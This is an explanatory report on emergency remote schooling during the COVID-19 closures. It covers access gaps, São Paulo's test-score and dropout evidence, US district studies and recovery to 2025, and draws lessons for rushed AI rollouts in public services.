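# Lessons from emergency remote schooling for the rushed use of AI in public services

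## How schools went remote in 2020

Emergency remote schooling was the attempt to keep teaching children after governments closed their schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. From early 2020, ministries of education moved lessons, and in some places exams and pupil records, onto video calls, websites, television, radio and paper. Much of the new equipment was edtech, meaning digital products for teaching, testing or running schools, and few of those products had been seriously tested. An emergency rollout puts a system into public use under time pressure, before the usual testing. Hospitals, benefits offices and other public services now carry out emergency rollouts of artificial intelligence (AI), often because of a queue or a legal deadline. Schools carried out emergency rollouts of edtech earlier and on a far larger scale, and researchers have had six years to study what happened.

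School closures spread within weeks. China was the only country to have closed its schools a few weeks before 4 March 2020. By that date thirteen countries had done so, disrupting the education of 290.5 million pupils, according to VOA Learning English. On 20 March England closed its schools to everyone except vulnerable children and the children of key workers. By then 137 countries had closed theirs, affecting 1.5 billion pupils, according to *‘Like a rug had been pulled from under you’*, a study of English teachers in the first weeks of lockdown. The United Nations' *Policy Brief* on education later put the total at nearly 1.6 billion learners in more than 190 countries, or 94 per cent of the world's students.

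School closures varied enormously in length. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a closure that began in March 2020 was planned to last four weeks but lasted six months. *Consequences of school closures due to COVID-19*, a study of four African countries, reports that Uganda kept its schools fully closed for 66 weeks and partly closed for another 23, while Senegal's figures were 12 and 10. UNICEF's *Reopening with Resilience* gives a worldwide average of 125 days of lessons under full closure up to August 2021, or 232 days with partial closures added. Counting partial closures matters because some countries, such as the United States, never closed all their schools at once. Some American pupils were nonetheless shut out on more than 400 school days. By October 2020, pupils in poorer countries had missed nearly four months of schooling, compared with six weeks in rich countries, according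 to the survey of 149 countries behind UNICEF's *What Have We Learnt?* (2020). Many ministries chose their stopgaps when they expected closures to last only weeks, and a stopgap that is good enough for four weeks may be a poor one after a year.

### What took the place of the classroom

Most education ministries offered several substitutes for classroom teaching at once. In surveys during 2020 and 2021, 91 per cent reported offering online platforms, 85 per cent television lessons, 82 per cent paper packs to take home, 70 per cent help by mobile phone and 54 per cent radio, according to UNICEF. Online teaching took several forms. In Chile, where connections were unreliable, a 2020 study found that 18 per cent of teachers taught live virtual classes, 22 per cent recorded their lessons and 56 per cent sent material by email or WhatsApp.

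These percentages measure what ministries offered, but far fewer pupils could receive it. UNICEF's August factsheet, *COVID-19* (2020), estimated that at least 463 million pupils, 31 per cent of the total, could not receive digital or broadcast lessons. Its analysts compared each country's remote-learning policy with household surveys of who owned the necessary equipment. The estimate is a best case because it counts a child with a television at home as within reach even if nobody could help with the lesson. Three in four of the unreachable pupils lived in rural areas. Television had the widest potential reach, at 62 per cent of pupils.

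A joint study by UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, found that about 1.3 billion children aged 3 to 17, two thirds of the age group, had no internet connection at home in 2020. UNICEF's *Two thirds of the world’s school-age children have no internet access* (2020) reports that 58 per cent of school-age children in the richest households had a connection at home, compared with 16 per cent in the poorest. In low-income countries, fewer than one in twenty had one.

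Again, fewer pupils used remote lessons than had access to them. UNICEF notes that only 5 per cent of primary pupils in Bangladesh used online materials in 2020. In Sri Lanka, 87 per cent of private-school pupils reported learning online, compared with 40 per cent of public-school pupils. Sierra Leone broadcast lessons for different ages at the same hour, so larger families with one television had to choose which child would watch. Mongolia quickly built a web portal of recorded lessons, although only 2 per cent of the poorest fifth of households had internet access. Worldwide, ministries chose phones less often than any other medium except radio, yet in Bangladesh over 92 per cent of the poorest households owned a mobile phone in 2016 and fewer than 6 per cent owned a television. Researchers later ran trials of tutoring by phone, with mixed results.

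The access gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. ITU (2026) estimates that 76 per cent of the world's population now uses the internet, with shares of 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. Any public service that moves online, with or without AI, will be harder to use for people without internet access.

### Emergency remote teaching and planned online courses

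In late March 2020, Hodges and colleagues, researchers in online education, foresaw that people would judge online learning by what happened that spring. Their EDUCAUSE Review article for universities, *The Difference Between Emergency Remote Teaching and Online Learning* (2020), proposed a separate name for that spring's teaching. Emergency remote teaching is a temporary move of ordinary classes to remote delivery because of a crisis, meant to provide quick and reliable access to some teaching until the crisis ends. Online learning, in their usage, means courses designed to run online from the start.

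The difference is preparation time. A university normally spends six to nine months preparing a fully online course, and lecturers tend to feel comfortable with one by the second or third time they teach it. In March 2020, universities had between a day and a few weeks. Course designers normally use those months to make decisions that affect how much students learn. They decide how large a class can be before the teacher can no longer give useful feedback, and whether students should meet live, which gives younger students helpful structure but usually doesn't offer adults the flexibility they need. They also plan how students will interact with the teacher and with each other, because research finds that integrating both kinds of interaction well improves results. An emergency course skips most of this planning. Campus support teams could have helped, but they were used to working with a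 small group of willing lecturers and now had to support everyone at once.

A bad result in 2020 is therefore evidence about a hurried switch to online teaching, and only weak evidence about online teaching in general. Similarly, if an AI tool that an office installed in a fortnight fails, the cause may be the tool, the rushed installation or both. Good results from a carefully prepared pilot are also weak evidence of how the same product will perform when staff have had no training and nobody has checked the data.

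### Two comparisons, two verdicts

Most of the school evidence comes from test scores. Researchers usually express changes in scores in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.10 s.d. moves a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 54 per cent of it. The median effective education programme achieves roughly that gain, so an effect of 0.30 s.d. in either direction is large.

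The cleanest way to find out what caused a change is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a programme, so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme rather than to the kind of family that signed up for it. Researchers could not randomly choose which countries closed their schools, so they often used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group or period. This method assumes that both would have changed alike without the closure. If researchers compare 2020 with 2019, they count the effects of everything else that went wrong in 2020, including illness and lost jobs, as effects of remote lessons. Comparing places that closed schools for longer with places that closed them for shorter periods is safer, because both went through the pandemic.

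Even with a perfect method, researchers must choose what to compare remote lessons with. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 100 points. The average pupil gains 40 points in an ordinary school year and none without lessons. When schools close, six pupils in ten can follow the remote lessons and gain 15 points each. The other four have no connection and gain nothing.

| Invented example | Points gained in the year | Against ordinary school | Against no school |
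|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who can follow remote lessons | 15 | −0.25 s.d. | +0.15 s.d. |
| Pupils who cannot | 0 | −0.40 s.d. | 0 |
| Average of all pupils | 9 | −0.31 s.d. | +0.09 s.d. |

Compared with ordinary school, remote lessons cost pupils more than three quarters of a year's progress. Compared with no school, the same lessons on the same test look about as good as a typical successful education programme. Both comparisons are valid, but the common phrase "learning loss" assumes the first, since it means the gap between what pupils learned and what similar pupils learned in normal years. Both averages also hide the 15-point gap that opened up between pupils with a connection and pupils without one.

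An AI system that sorts benefit claims raises the same difficulty. It may make more mistakes than an office with enough trained staff, yet still be an improvement on a backlog in which claimants wait months for any answer. People who want to sell or defend such a system have an incentive to compare it with the backlog, while its critics will compare it with the well-run office.

Hodges and colleagues would have given the scores little weight. They saw no real value in comparing a face-to-face course with its online version, because too many other things differ between the two. They advised universities to look first at whether the technology, support staff and planning had been adequate. This is sensible advice for a university that wants to improve its courses. But a minister deciding whether to reopen schools needs the comparison, even if it is confounded, because the choice is between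 schools and remote lessons as they actually are, with all their flaws.

### Progress, rescue or tragedy

The fullest account of the period is UNESCO's *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* (2023), a book of some 650 pages. It describes three readings of what happened. In the first, the pandemic pushed schools, however haltingly, into a desirable digital future. In the second, technology was an imperfect salvation that kept many pupils learning but missed others. UNESCO rejects both in favour of the third, "a more sombre picture" of exclusion, widening inequality and unintended harm. The commercial edition (2025), by the UNESCO specialist Mark West, is divided into three acts, on the hope of salvation by technology, the reality and new directions.

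UNESCO's book argues that remote schooling was a tragedy, first because it failed to reach so many pupils. In May 2020, 60 per cent of national remote-learning programmes relied entirely on the internet, and nearly 500 million of the pupils they were meant for had no connection at home. Natasha Singer's news report *Dependence on tech caused staggering education inequality, UN agency says* gives these and the following figures from the book. In the United States, inadequate connections or equipment cut off a third of pupils in 2020. In Pakistan in 2021, 30 per cent of households had heard of the remote programmes and fewer than half of those had the technology to join, so under 15 per cent could take part. UNESCO also argues that results stalled or fell sharply even among children with devices and a connection, that pupils spent less time on formal learning, and that companies such as Google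 and Zoom gained extraordinary influence over public schools.

Those last results are strong evidence against the idea of forced progress. They are weaker evidence against the idea of an imperfect rescue, because pupils could have learned less than in ordinary school but more than with no school at all. Data from São Paulo in Brazil were later used to estimate the gap between remote and ordinary lessons. To show that remote schooling was a tragedy, UNESCO must also compare it with what governments could have done instead. It names paper packs for every pupil, lessons by radio or television, and earlier reopening, and argues that enthusiasm for online learning crowded these out of public debate.

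The argument for reopening is strong, at least for learning, but the argument for paper and broadcasting is weaker. UNICEF found that more than 80 per cent of ministries offered television lessons and paper packs at some level of schooling during 2020 and 2021, which suggests that many added them after the online-only spring, or that the two counts measured different things. Many pupils also didn't use broadcast lessons. In Pakistan, where television was the most used substitute, 32 per cent of rural pupils and 25 per cent of urban pupils reported watching them. Low technology would probably have reached more children, but household ownership figures can't show whether it would have taught them more.

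West also devotes a section to whether remote lessons helped to prolong the closures. If they did, comparing them with no school at all is unfair, because schools would have reopened sooner without them. A similar problem would arise if an office bought software to cope with its backlog and then put off hiring.

Reactions to the book partly reflected the interests of those responding. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, welcomed it as proof that physical schools matter. Singer reports that Jean-Claude Brizard, head of Digital Promise, a non-profit that receives funding from Google, HP and Verizon, agreed that technology was no cure-all but said online tools had made teaching more individual. UNESCO itself drew a lesson for AI, urging schools to make sure that chatbots bring pupils a concrete benefit before introducing them.

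### Questions to ask of any emergency rollout

The disputes over remote schooling come down to a handful of questions, which apply equally to an algorithm in a hospital or a benefits office:

- What did the technology replace? It may have stood in for a working service, a failing one or nothing, and there may have been a cheaper substitute that nobody tried.
- What did people know beforehand? Decades of research on planned online courses existed in 2020, and very little of it dealt with a switch made in days.
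- Whom did it leave out? Averages conceal this, and so do counts of what a ministry offered.
- Who could refuse? A pupil or claimant can say no only if there is a fallback, a way to get the service without the technology, such as a phone line, a paper form or a member of staff.
- How did errors come to light? Some systems produce false flags, cases in which an honest or eligible person comes out as suspect or ineligible. It matters whether the authority found these itself or waited for the people concerned to complain.
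- What stayed? Emergency remote teaching was temporary by definition, but contracts, accounts and habits can outlast an emergency unless permission to use the system carries an exit date, on which it lapses if nobody renews it on evidence.

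## São Paulo's switch to remote lessons

The Brazilian state of São Paulo kept testing its pupils every quarter while its schools were closed, which most school systems did not do. Raw test scores were higher in 2020 than in 2019, and the state officially recorded no dropouts in 2021. But Lichand, Doria and colleagues (2022), using the state's records in *The impacts of remote learning in secondary education during the pandemic in Brazil*, estimated that pupils had learned about a quarter of what they would have learned in class, and that the share at high risk of dropping out had more than quadrupled. Their data covered about 2.2 million pupils in the last seven years of state schooling.

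### What the state offered

São Paulo closed its schools on 16 March 2020. Its education department, Seduc-SP, brought the school holidays forward to gain time and launched the Centro de Mídias (Media Centre) platform on 3 April. In a bulletin that month, Seduc-SP (2020) told families that the company IP.TV had donated the app and that lessons would count as school days from 22 April. The state promised to pay the four largest mobile operators so that pupils could follow lessons on a phone at no cost. It also broadcast live lessons on free television, according to Seduc-SP's user guide, *Orientações para uso* (2020). Pupils could collect and return paper exams at the school gate.

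This was better than what many governments offered, since families without internet access still had television and paper. Lichand and colleagues cite an assessment that put the quality of São Paulo's response close to the median for Brazil. After a year, the education department, Seduc-SP, reported in *O impacto da pandemia na educação* that 3 million state pupils and teachers had used the platform. The number of pupils on the app rose from 1.9 million to 2.85 million once in-person activities resumed, so it reached fewer pupils when lessons were only remote and they needed it most.

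### How the calendar made an experiment

In a natural experiment, events rather than researchers change one thing while leaving others the same. São Paulo had one because its schools closed at the very end of the first quarter of 2020, when little remained except the exams. Pupils therefore had in-person lessons and remote exams that quarter, then remote lessons and remote exams for the other three. In 2019, both lessons and exams were in person.

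The exams were optional standardised tests in maths and Portuguese, and at least 80 per cent of pupils took them even during the closures. Teachers had no reason to inflate the results, because the exams did not affect whether a pupil moved up a year, and no way to do so, because outside graders scored them. Teachers did appear to be generous in their own grading, as the marks they gave in early 2020 bunched around the pass mark.

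The table below shows the calculation. Lichand and colleagues published three of its figures: the normal gain of 0.44 s.d. between the first and last quarters of 2019, the 0.65 s.d. difference between the ends of the two years, and the corrected effect of −0.32 s.d. The other figures are calculated from these and are approximate because the estimates use slightly different groups of pupils.

| Average score, with early 2019 set at zero (s.d.) | First quarter | Last quarter | Gain during the year |
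|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: lessons and tests in school | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2020: remote tests all year, remote lessons after the first quarter | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| 2020 minus 2019 | +0.97 | +0.65 | −0.32 |

Between the first and last quarters of 2020, pupils gained 0.12 s.d., or 27.5 per cent of the 0.44 s.d. they would normally have gained. Comparing only the last quarters of 2019 and 2020 would instead show a rise of 0.65 s.d., more than six times the effect of a typical successful education programme. But the 2020 pupils were already 0.97 s.d. ahead in the first quarter, when both years' pupils had been taught in classrooms, so remote lessons cannot have caused their lead. The lead shrank by 0.32 s.d. by the end of the year, which is the difference-in-differences estimate.

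A dashboard could have shown rising scores all year while pupils fell further behind. When Lichand and colleagues subtracted the change between 2018 and 2019 to allow for the trend, they still got a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, because this method also compares remote tests with tests taken in school.

### Why the plain comparison misled

Lichand and colleagues point to two probable causes, changes in the tests and in who took them. The 2020 tests covered a simplified curriculum, and pupils had two days to finish instead of a couple of hours. Pupils working at home could presumably also get help. Weaker pupils, non-white pupils and pupils from poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to take the test than they had been in 2019, which raised the average.

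The change in the tests probably contributed more to the jump in scores than the missing pupils did. Even if every pupil had taken the test in 2019 and the fifth missing in 2020 were the weakest, their absence would have raised the average by only about 0.35 s.d., assuming scores follow a bell curve. The first-quarter jump was 0.97 s.d. Adjusting for the characteristics of the pupils who took each test barely changed the corrected estimate, which stayed between −0.30 and −0.32 s.d.

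The correction depends on the assumption that the new conditions inflated scores by the same amount in every quarter. This is more plausible because the curriculum had already been simplified by the time of the first-quarter test. However, an easier test leaves strong pupils less room to improve, which would make learning look slower than it was. This could explain part of the 0.32 s.d., though probably not most of it.

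Seduc-SP's own evidence also contradicts the apparent gains. In early 2021 it sent outside examiners to test a representative sample of about 20,000 pupils. Compared with the 2019 national test, average maths scores were 14 points lower in the ninth year of school and 18 points lower in the final year. The department estimated that closing these gaps would take more than three years at the state's recent pace of progress. This comparison probably overstates the loss, because the 2021 pupils were tested at the start of the school year and the 2019 pupils near the end. A fairer comparison in the same report follows one cohort of younger children from the end of their third year to the start of their fifth. Their maths average fell from 212 to 196 in those fifteen months, while their Portuguese average rose by only 7 points.

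São Paulo happened to change its tests before it changed its lessons, so researchers had a baseline under the new test conditions. A benefits office that introduces an AI system and a new online form on the same day has no such baseline. If its error rate then falls, the system may be more accurate, or the claimants with the most complicated cases may have given up on the form. Using the new form with the old decision process for a few weeks first would help to tell these explanations apart.

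### The pupils who vanished from the records

Brazilian statistics count pupils who stop attending during the year separately from those who do not enrol the following year. São Paulo re-enrolled everyone automatically at the start of 2021. According to *How much did children really learn with remote classes during the pandemic?*, a plain-language account of the study, this was meant to ensure that nobody lost a school place because of a poor connection or a parent's reluctance to come in and sign. It also made the official dropout rate 0 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent among secondary pupils in a typical year.

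Other official figures had similar gaps. The federal education ministry's *Panorama Educação Básica 2023* (MEC, 2024) puts dropout from São Paulo's public high schools between 2020 and 2021 at 2.5 per cent. For *Abandono no ensino médio brasileiro entre 2019 e 2021* (2023), a report for the Brazilian policy institute Inesc, Manhas obtained School Census figures on departures during the year through a freedom-of-information request. They show 30,312 high-school pupils leaving in São Paulo in 2019, 6,358 in 2020 and 53,153 in 2021. Manhas suggests that schools missed many departures in 2020 because everyone was nominally learning from home, and that some of these appeared in the 2021 count.

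Because automatic re-enrolment hid dropout, Lichand and colleagues counted a pupil as being at high risk of dropping out if teachers had recorded no mark in either maths or Portuguese for the quarter. At the end of 2019, 1.7 per cent of pupils met this definition. Remote schooling raised the share by 6.2 percentage points, to roughly 8 per cent, which they report as a 365 per cent increase. The measure had some predictive power. Pupils without marks in 2019 were about seven times as likely as others not to be enrolled the following year. Pupils without marks in 2020 were almost nine times as likely as others not to attend a single class in early 2021, when every municipality had authorised schools to reopen.

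They also suggested that actual dropout could have risen from 10 to 35 per cent, based on the usual dropout rate and a pre-pandemic correlation of about 0.7 between missing marks and actual dropout. This extrapolation is weak. In 2019 nearly nine in ten of the pupils who dropped out did have marks on record, so missing marks captured only a small part of the problem. If pupils without marks had remained seven times as likely to leave, and everyone else had left at the usual rate, the increase in missing marks would have raised total dropout to about 13 per cent. Reaching 35 per cent would require far more departures among pupils who were still receiving marks. Nobody has shown that this happened, though it is possible, because lenient teachers may have given marks to pupils who had stopped taking part.

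The census figures also suggest a smaller number. Departures in 2020 and 2021 totaled 59,511, slightly fewer than two years at the 2019 level. The figures cover only high schools and departures during the year, and even within those limits they may miss people. There is good evidence that many more pupils lost touch with school, but much weaker evidence on how many left permanently.

Public services often relax their rules in an emergency, and they should. If an office renews every benefit claim automatically, it protects people who cannot fill in a form, but it loses its usual way of noticing when someone is out of contact. It needs another way, such as counting the people who have not logged in, called or replied for three months.

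### Who lost most, and what reopening changed

Pupils in every school year lost 60 per cent or more of normal learning. By the third quarter, they had learned about 40 per cent of the usual amount in Portuguese and 20 per cent in maths. Losses were greater for girls, non-white pupils, and pupils in poorer neighbourhoods or in schools that had offered no online activities before the pandemic. Many of these pupils were also the most likely to miss the tests, so an average of those who took them would have understated the losses.

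Schools with earlier online experience still lost a great deal of learning, but less than other schools, which fits the argument of Hodges and colleagues that preparation matters. These schools may also have had better equipment or richer families to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that preparation helped.

The reopening offers a second test. From November 2020 some municipalities let high-school pupils return to class, while middle-school pupils could attend only optional activities such as catch-up sessions. Lichand and colleagues compared the change in high-school scores between municipalities that authorised reopening and those that did not. They then subtracted the same difference for middle-school pupils, to account for other possible differences between the two groups of municipalities. High-school scores rose by an extra 0.023 s.d. where reopening was authorised. Middle-school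 scores did not change, which suggests that the optional activities did little for learning.

An extra 0.023 s.d. is small, but schools had at most five weeks to produce it. The effect on pupils who did return was probably larger, because the researchers knew only which municipalities had permitted classes, not which schools had opened. They describe the gain as 20 per cent, meaning a fifth of the roughly 0.12 s.d. pupils gained during the whole remote period. In municipalities that reopened, pupils still lost about two thirds of normal learning, compared with nearly three quarters elsewhere. Reopening made no detectable difference to dropout risk. A later paper, *Preparing for the next pandemic*, cites the study as evidence that a return to school largely redressed the harm, which these numbers do not support.

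### Remote lessons or a hard year at home

The estimate of 0.32 s.d. could still include the effects of illness, lost income and months indoors as well as remote lessons. Lichand and colleagues tried to separate these effects by checking whether pupils fared worse in municipalities with more COVID-19 cases or deaths. Test-score losses did not vary systematically with local cases. Dropout risk seemed to rise slightly more where there were more cases, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even where there were fewest cases, dropout risk rose by at least 247 per cent.

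This check removes only the strains that rose and fell with local infections. A shortage of quiet space, a parent's lost job in a statewide recession or loneliness could have hurt pupils everywhere about equally, and the estimate would count that harm as an effect of remote lessons. The estimate also combines the effects of the app, the television broadcasts and the paper packs, so it is of little help to somebody choosing between two products.

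There is good evidence that São Paulo's remote lessons remained worse than ordinary ones after months of practice. Most of the test-score loss arose in the first remote quarter, so the damage could have come from the sudden switch and faded as teachers got used to teaching remotely. But Lichand and colleagues point out that dropout risk surged after the third quarter, and that a return to class raised scores eight months into remote teaching. These findings are weaker evidence about planned online courses.

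The study also has no group of pupils who received no lessons, so part of the 0.12 s.d. gain may be what pupils would have picked up anyway by growing older and taking more tests. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for the research under a partnership with Seduc-SP, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Impacts of Remote Learning in Secondary Education* (Lichand, Dória and colleagues, 2021). The department was working to bring pupils back at the time, so the findings supported its reopening policy even though they reflected badly on its remote lessons.

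Going back to school did not close the gap by itself. *The lasting impacts of remote learning in the absence of remedial policies* (Lichand and Doria, 2024) compared pupils who returned in late 2020 with those who returned only in 2021, and found that the extra losses from longer remote teaching did not fade. Across the state's 645 municipalities, recovery was stronger where local governments had adopted remedial teaching policies.

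## American school districts: time spent remote, losses and recovery

São Paulo's government closed all its state schools at once, so researchers there mostly had to compare one year with another. In the United States, local leaders decided how to teach during the 2020–21 school year. Some districts, the local bodies that run public schools, kept classrooms open all year, while others taught online for months or ran a hybrid of the two, so researchers could compare neighbouring districts to estimate how extra remote teaching affected test scores.

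*Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, a study of 11 states by Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023), found that districts in Virginia offered full-time classroom teaching for an average of 9.7 per cent of the school year, and those in Wyoming for 86.5 per cent. Districts with better results before the pandemic offered more classroom teaching, as did those with more Republican voters, while districts with more Black, Hispanic or poor pupils offered less. Places with more COVID-19 cases also had more classroom teaching, probably because they had looser restrictions in general. Simply comparing open and closed districts would therefore mix up the effect of remote teaching with older differences between the places.

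### What a remote year cost

Jack and colleagues measured how the share of pupils in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) who passed their state's tests changed between spring 2019 and spring 2021. On average, pass rates fell by 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English. They then compared districts within the same commuting zone, an area in which people live and work, because such districts had similar infection rates, restrictions and job losses.

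Maths pass rates fell by 13.4 points less in districts that offered classroom teaching all year than in neighbouring districts that stayed online all year, and English pass rates fell by 8.3 points less. Hybrid teaching avoided about half of the maths loss. The results were nearly the same whether the researchers compared districts within a whole state or within a single county.

Pass rates miss some losses, such as when a pupil drops from well above the pass mark to just above it. But remote districts also had more pupils in the lowest score band in maths and fewer in the highest, so the damage was not confined to pupils near the pass mark. Fewer pupils took the tests in remote districts, and the missing ones came disproportionately from groups that usually score lower, so the study probably understates the harm.

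The other main study, *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, 2022), followed 2.1 million individual pupils in nearly 10,000 schools, using their scores on tests run by the non-profit NWEA. These tests adjust the difficulty of the questions to each pupil's answers, so they can measure children far below grade level. Nearly all the pupils took them at school, which avoids the inflated scores that São Paulo got when pupils took tests at home.

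The researchers used pupils tested in autumn 2017 and again in autumn 2019 to work out how much a child with a given starting score, background and type of school normally gains in two years. From this they predicted the autumn 2021 scores of pupils tested in autumn 2019. They then subtracted the predicted score from the real one and checked whether the shortfall grew with the share of 2020–21 that a school had spent remote, according to weekly records kept by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. They also allowed for small pre-pandemic differences in growth between schools that later went remote and schools that did not.

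The table gives their maths results. The figures for middle-poverty schools are sums of the published estimates. Each figure is the extra loss compared with similar schools that stayed in person all year.

| Share of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches | Hybrid all year (s.d.) | Remote all year (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 per cent (low poverty) | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| 25 to 75 per cent (middle poverty) | −0.08 | −0.29 |
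| Over 75 per cent (high poverty) | −0.15 | −0.36 |

Even in low-poverty schools, pupils who spent a year remote lost twice as much in maths as pupils typically gain from a successful education programme. Losses in reading were smaller but followed a similar pattern. Pupils in schools that were never fully remote in 2020–21 also fell short, by about 0.17 s.d. in maths. Those schools had taught remotely in the spring of 2020 too, and their pupils had lived through the same pandemic.

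About 29 per cent of the pupils tested in 2019 had no score in 2021, and the sample underrepresented Hispanic pupils and high-poverty schools. Adjusting for the share of pupils tested barely changed the results. A more serious doubt, which Goldhaber and colleagues raise themselves, is that family hardship in some districts may have both lowered scores and persuaded officials to keep schools closed. Comparing near neighbours reduces this doubt but can't remove it. The two studies used different tests and have different weaknesses, but both found large losses, so it is hard to believe that remote teaching was harmless.

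### Poor schools stayed remote longer and lost more each week

High-poverty schools spent about 5.5 more weeks in remote teaching than other schools. In the states that used remote teaching most, such as California and Illinois, they spent nine more weeks than low-poverty schools. In states that reopened early, such as Florida and Texas, the difference was about two weeks. Population density and local infection rates explain little of the overall gap, which was still 4.6 weeks after adjusting for them.

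High-poverty schools also lost more for each week they were remote. The losses in the table, spread over a 36-week school year, come to about 0.010 s.d. a week in high-poverty schools and 0.006 in low-poverty ones.

Goldhaber and colleagues found that the gap in maths scores between high- and low-poverty schools widened by 0.168 standard deviations more than they expected between 2019 and 2021. The longer time that high-poverty schools spent in remote or hybrid teaching accounts for 30 per cent of that extra widening, and the greater harm such teaching did there accounts for 51 per cent. Most of the rest reflects differences in pupils' race and earlier scores.

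In schools that stayed open all year, the maths gap did not widen, but the reading gap did. The widening in those schools accounts for about a quarter of the reading gap's total growth. Children learn maths mainly at school but pick up much of their reading at home, so strain on families may have hurt reading even where classrooms were open.

Nobody has shown exactly why a week of remote schooling did more harm in poor schools. The district's choice of platform probably doesn't explain it, because the difference was just as large between schools in the same district. Differences between classmates don't explain much either. Black pupils fell 0.101 s.d. further behind white pupils with similar earlier scores, but only 0.036 s.d. further behind white pupils at the same school. That points to something children at a school share, such as its staffing, local internet connections or hardship in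 the neighbourhood. Jack and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of classroom teaching in maths was about twice as large in a district where all pupils were Black as in one where none were.

A benefits agency that tracks only which offices use a new AI tool, and for how long, could similarly miss most of the inequality, because its poorest claimants may get worse results than other claimants in each week they depend on the tool.

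### Recovery by 2025

By spring 2022 the average pupil in grades 3 to 8 had lost half a year's normal progress in maths and a third of a year's in reading, according to the Center for Education Policy Research's *Education Scorecard* page. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth produce the Scorecard by converting state test results to a common scale, which lets them compare districts across the country. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist, worked on both the Scorecard and the study of NWEA scores.

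*From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (2026), the May edition, follows scores up to spring 2025. Recovery since 2022 was U-shaped, with the richest and poorest districts improving most and those in the middle least. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) defines the middle as districts where 30 to 70 per cent of pupils receive subsidised lunches. The poorest districts received most of the federal relief money, and the richest had their own money and well-placed families. The middle districts had too little of either kind of support.

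The researchers estimate that without the relief money the average high-poverty district would have stayed at its 2022 level. On that estimate, relief was the main cause of the recovery in poor districts, but the recovery was small. Donald's *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* (2026) reports that pupils in the poorest schools had fallen 0.7 of a grade behind in maths by 2022 and have regained only a fraction of that. Only Louisiana has returned to its 2019 level in both subjects, according to Michigan Public's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026).

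Absence slowed the recovery slightly. In 2024–25, 23 per cent of pupils were chronically absent, compared with 15 per cent before the pandemic, and a return to the old rate would have added 0.03 to 0.05 of a grade to the recovery. Results for the latest year may be overstated, because the Scorecard relies on state tests for changes between 2024 and 2025, and these tend to show better trends than the main federal test, according to Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* (2026).

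Federal test results published in June 2026 provide a separate check. They come from the long-term trend tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which have put largely the same kinds of questions to national samples of children since the 1970s. Nine-year-olds dropped five points in reading and seven in maths between 2020 and 2022 (Fortune, 2026). *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9 and 13-Year-Olds* (National Assessment Governing Board, 2026) reports that they gained four points in both subjects between 2022 and 2025. This returned reading at that age to about its 2020 level, but not maths. Thirteen-year-olds made no progress after 2023 and remain almost ten points below 2020 in maths and four points below in reading.

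The average for nine-year-olds rose largely because children who had missed less school replaced children who had missed more in the tested group. Those tested in early 2025 were four or five when schools closed, so most had not started school. Federal officials attributed the gain to this, according to International Business Times UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026). The thirteen-year-olds had been eight or nine, and their results give little sign that children who missed lessons have made them up.

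### A decline older than the closures

American scores were falling before any school closed. The Scorecard dates the start of this "learning recession" to 2013, after two decades of gains. Reading scores fell as fast between 2017 and 2019 as between 2019 and 2022. Sean Reardon of Stanford, one of the Scorecard's researchers, said that from the scores of the last ten or twelve years "you wouldn't really know there was a pandemic effect".

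Reading also kept falling after schools reopened. In the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), American reading scores dropped 14 points between 2022 and 2025. Schwartz (2026) equates that to six or seven months of learning in *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science*. American maths and science scores barely moved. The OECD reports that reading scores across its member countries fell 28 points between 2015 and 2025, about a year and a half of learning, and fell especially steeply in the last three years.

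Nobody knows what caused the older decline. Kane suggests social media and the weakening of federal rules that had punished schools for low scores, but he admits the evidence for both is circumstantial. Scores also fell among children too young to use social media much. The federal rules had helped most in maths, but the most persistent declines have been in reading.

These trends are good evidence that remote teaching did not cause the whole decline, but they can't show that it did little harm. AEI's *Education Scorecard Looks Beyond Recovery* (2026) points out that the pandemic caused much more of the loss in maths than in reading, and that maths scores began to recover immediately afterwards. Reading scores may have fallen more sharply than the national average shows, then partly rebounded. Jack and colleagues measured the damage in spring 2021, just after the remote year, whereas the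 Scorecard's 2022 figures come after most pupils had spent another year in classrooms.

The 2025 PISA results are hard to interpret because the 15-year-olds tested were nine or ten when schools closed, and gaps in what they learned then could have persisted after schools reopened. But remote teaching hurt maths more than reading, so if those gaps were the main reason for the latest American drop, maths scores should have fallen too. Only reading scores fell, which suggests a different cause.

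The district studies compare remote schools with open ones, which cancels out anything that affected both, including phones, federal policy and the general strain of the pandemic. They are therefore strong evidence that remote teaching did extra damage, but they don't directly measure its share of the national loss.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much remote and hybrid teaching contributed to the maths shortfall. Pupils in the NWEA sample spent on average 21 per cent of 2020–21 in remote teaching and 47 per cent in hybrid teaching. At the rates of loss for middle-poverty schools, that lowered scores by about 0.10 s.d. The average shortfall by autumn 2021 was about 0.25 s.d., so remote and hybrid teaching in 2020–21 account for roughly two fifths of it. The remainder includes the effects of the remote spring of 2020, the other strains of the pandemic and any worsening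 of the older decline. If the older decline had continued at the same pace, it would add little to the shortfall, because Goldhaber and colleagues based their predictions on 2017–19, when scores were already falling.

### What the relief money required

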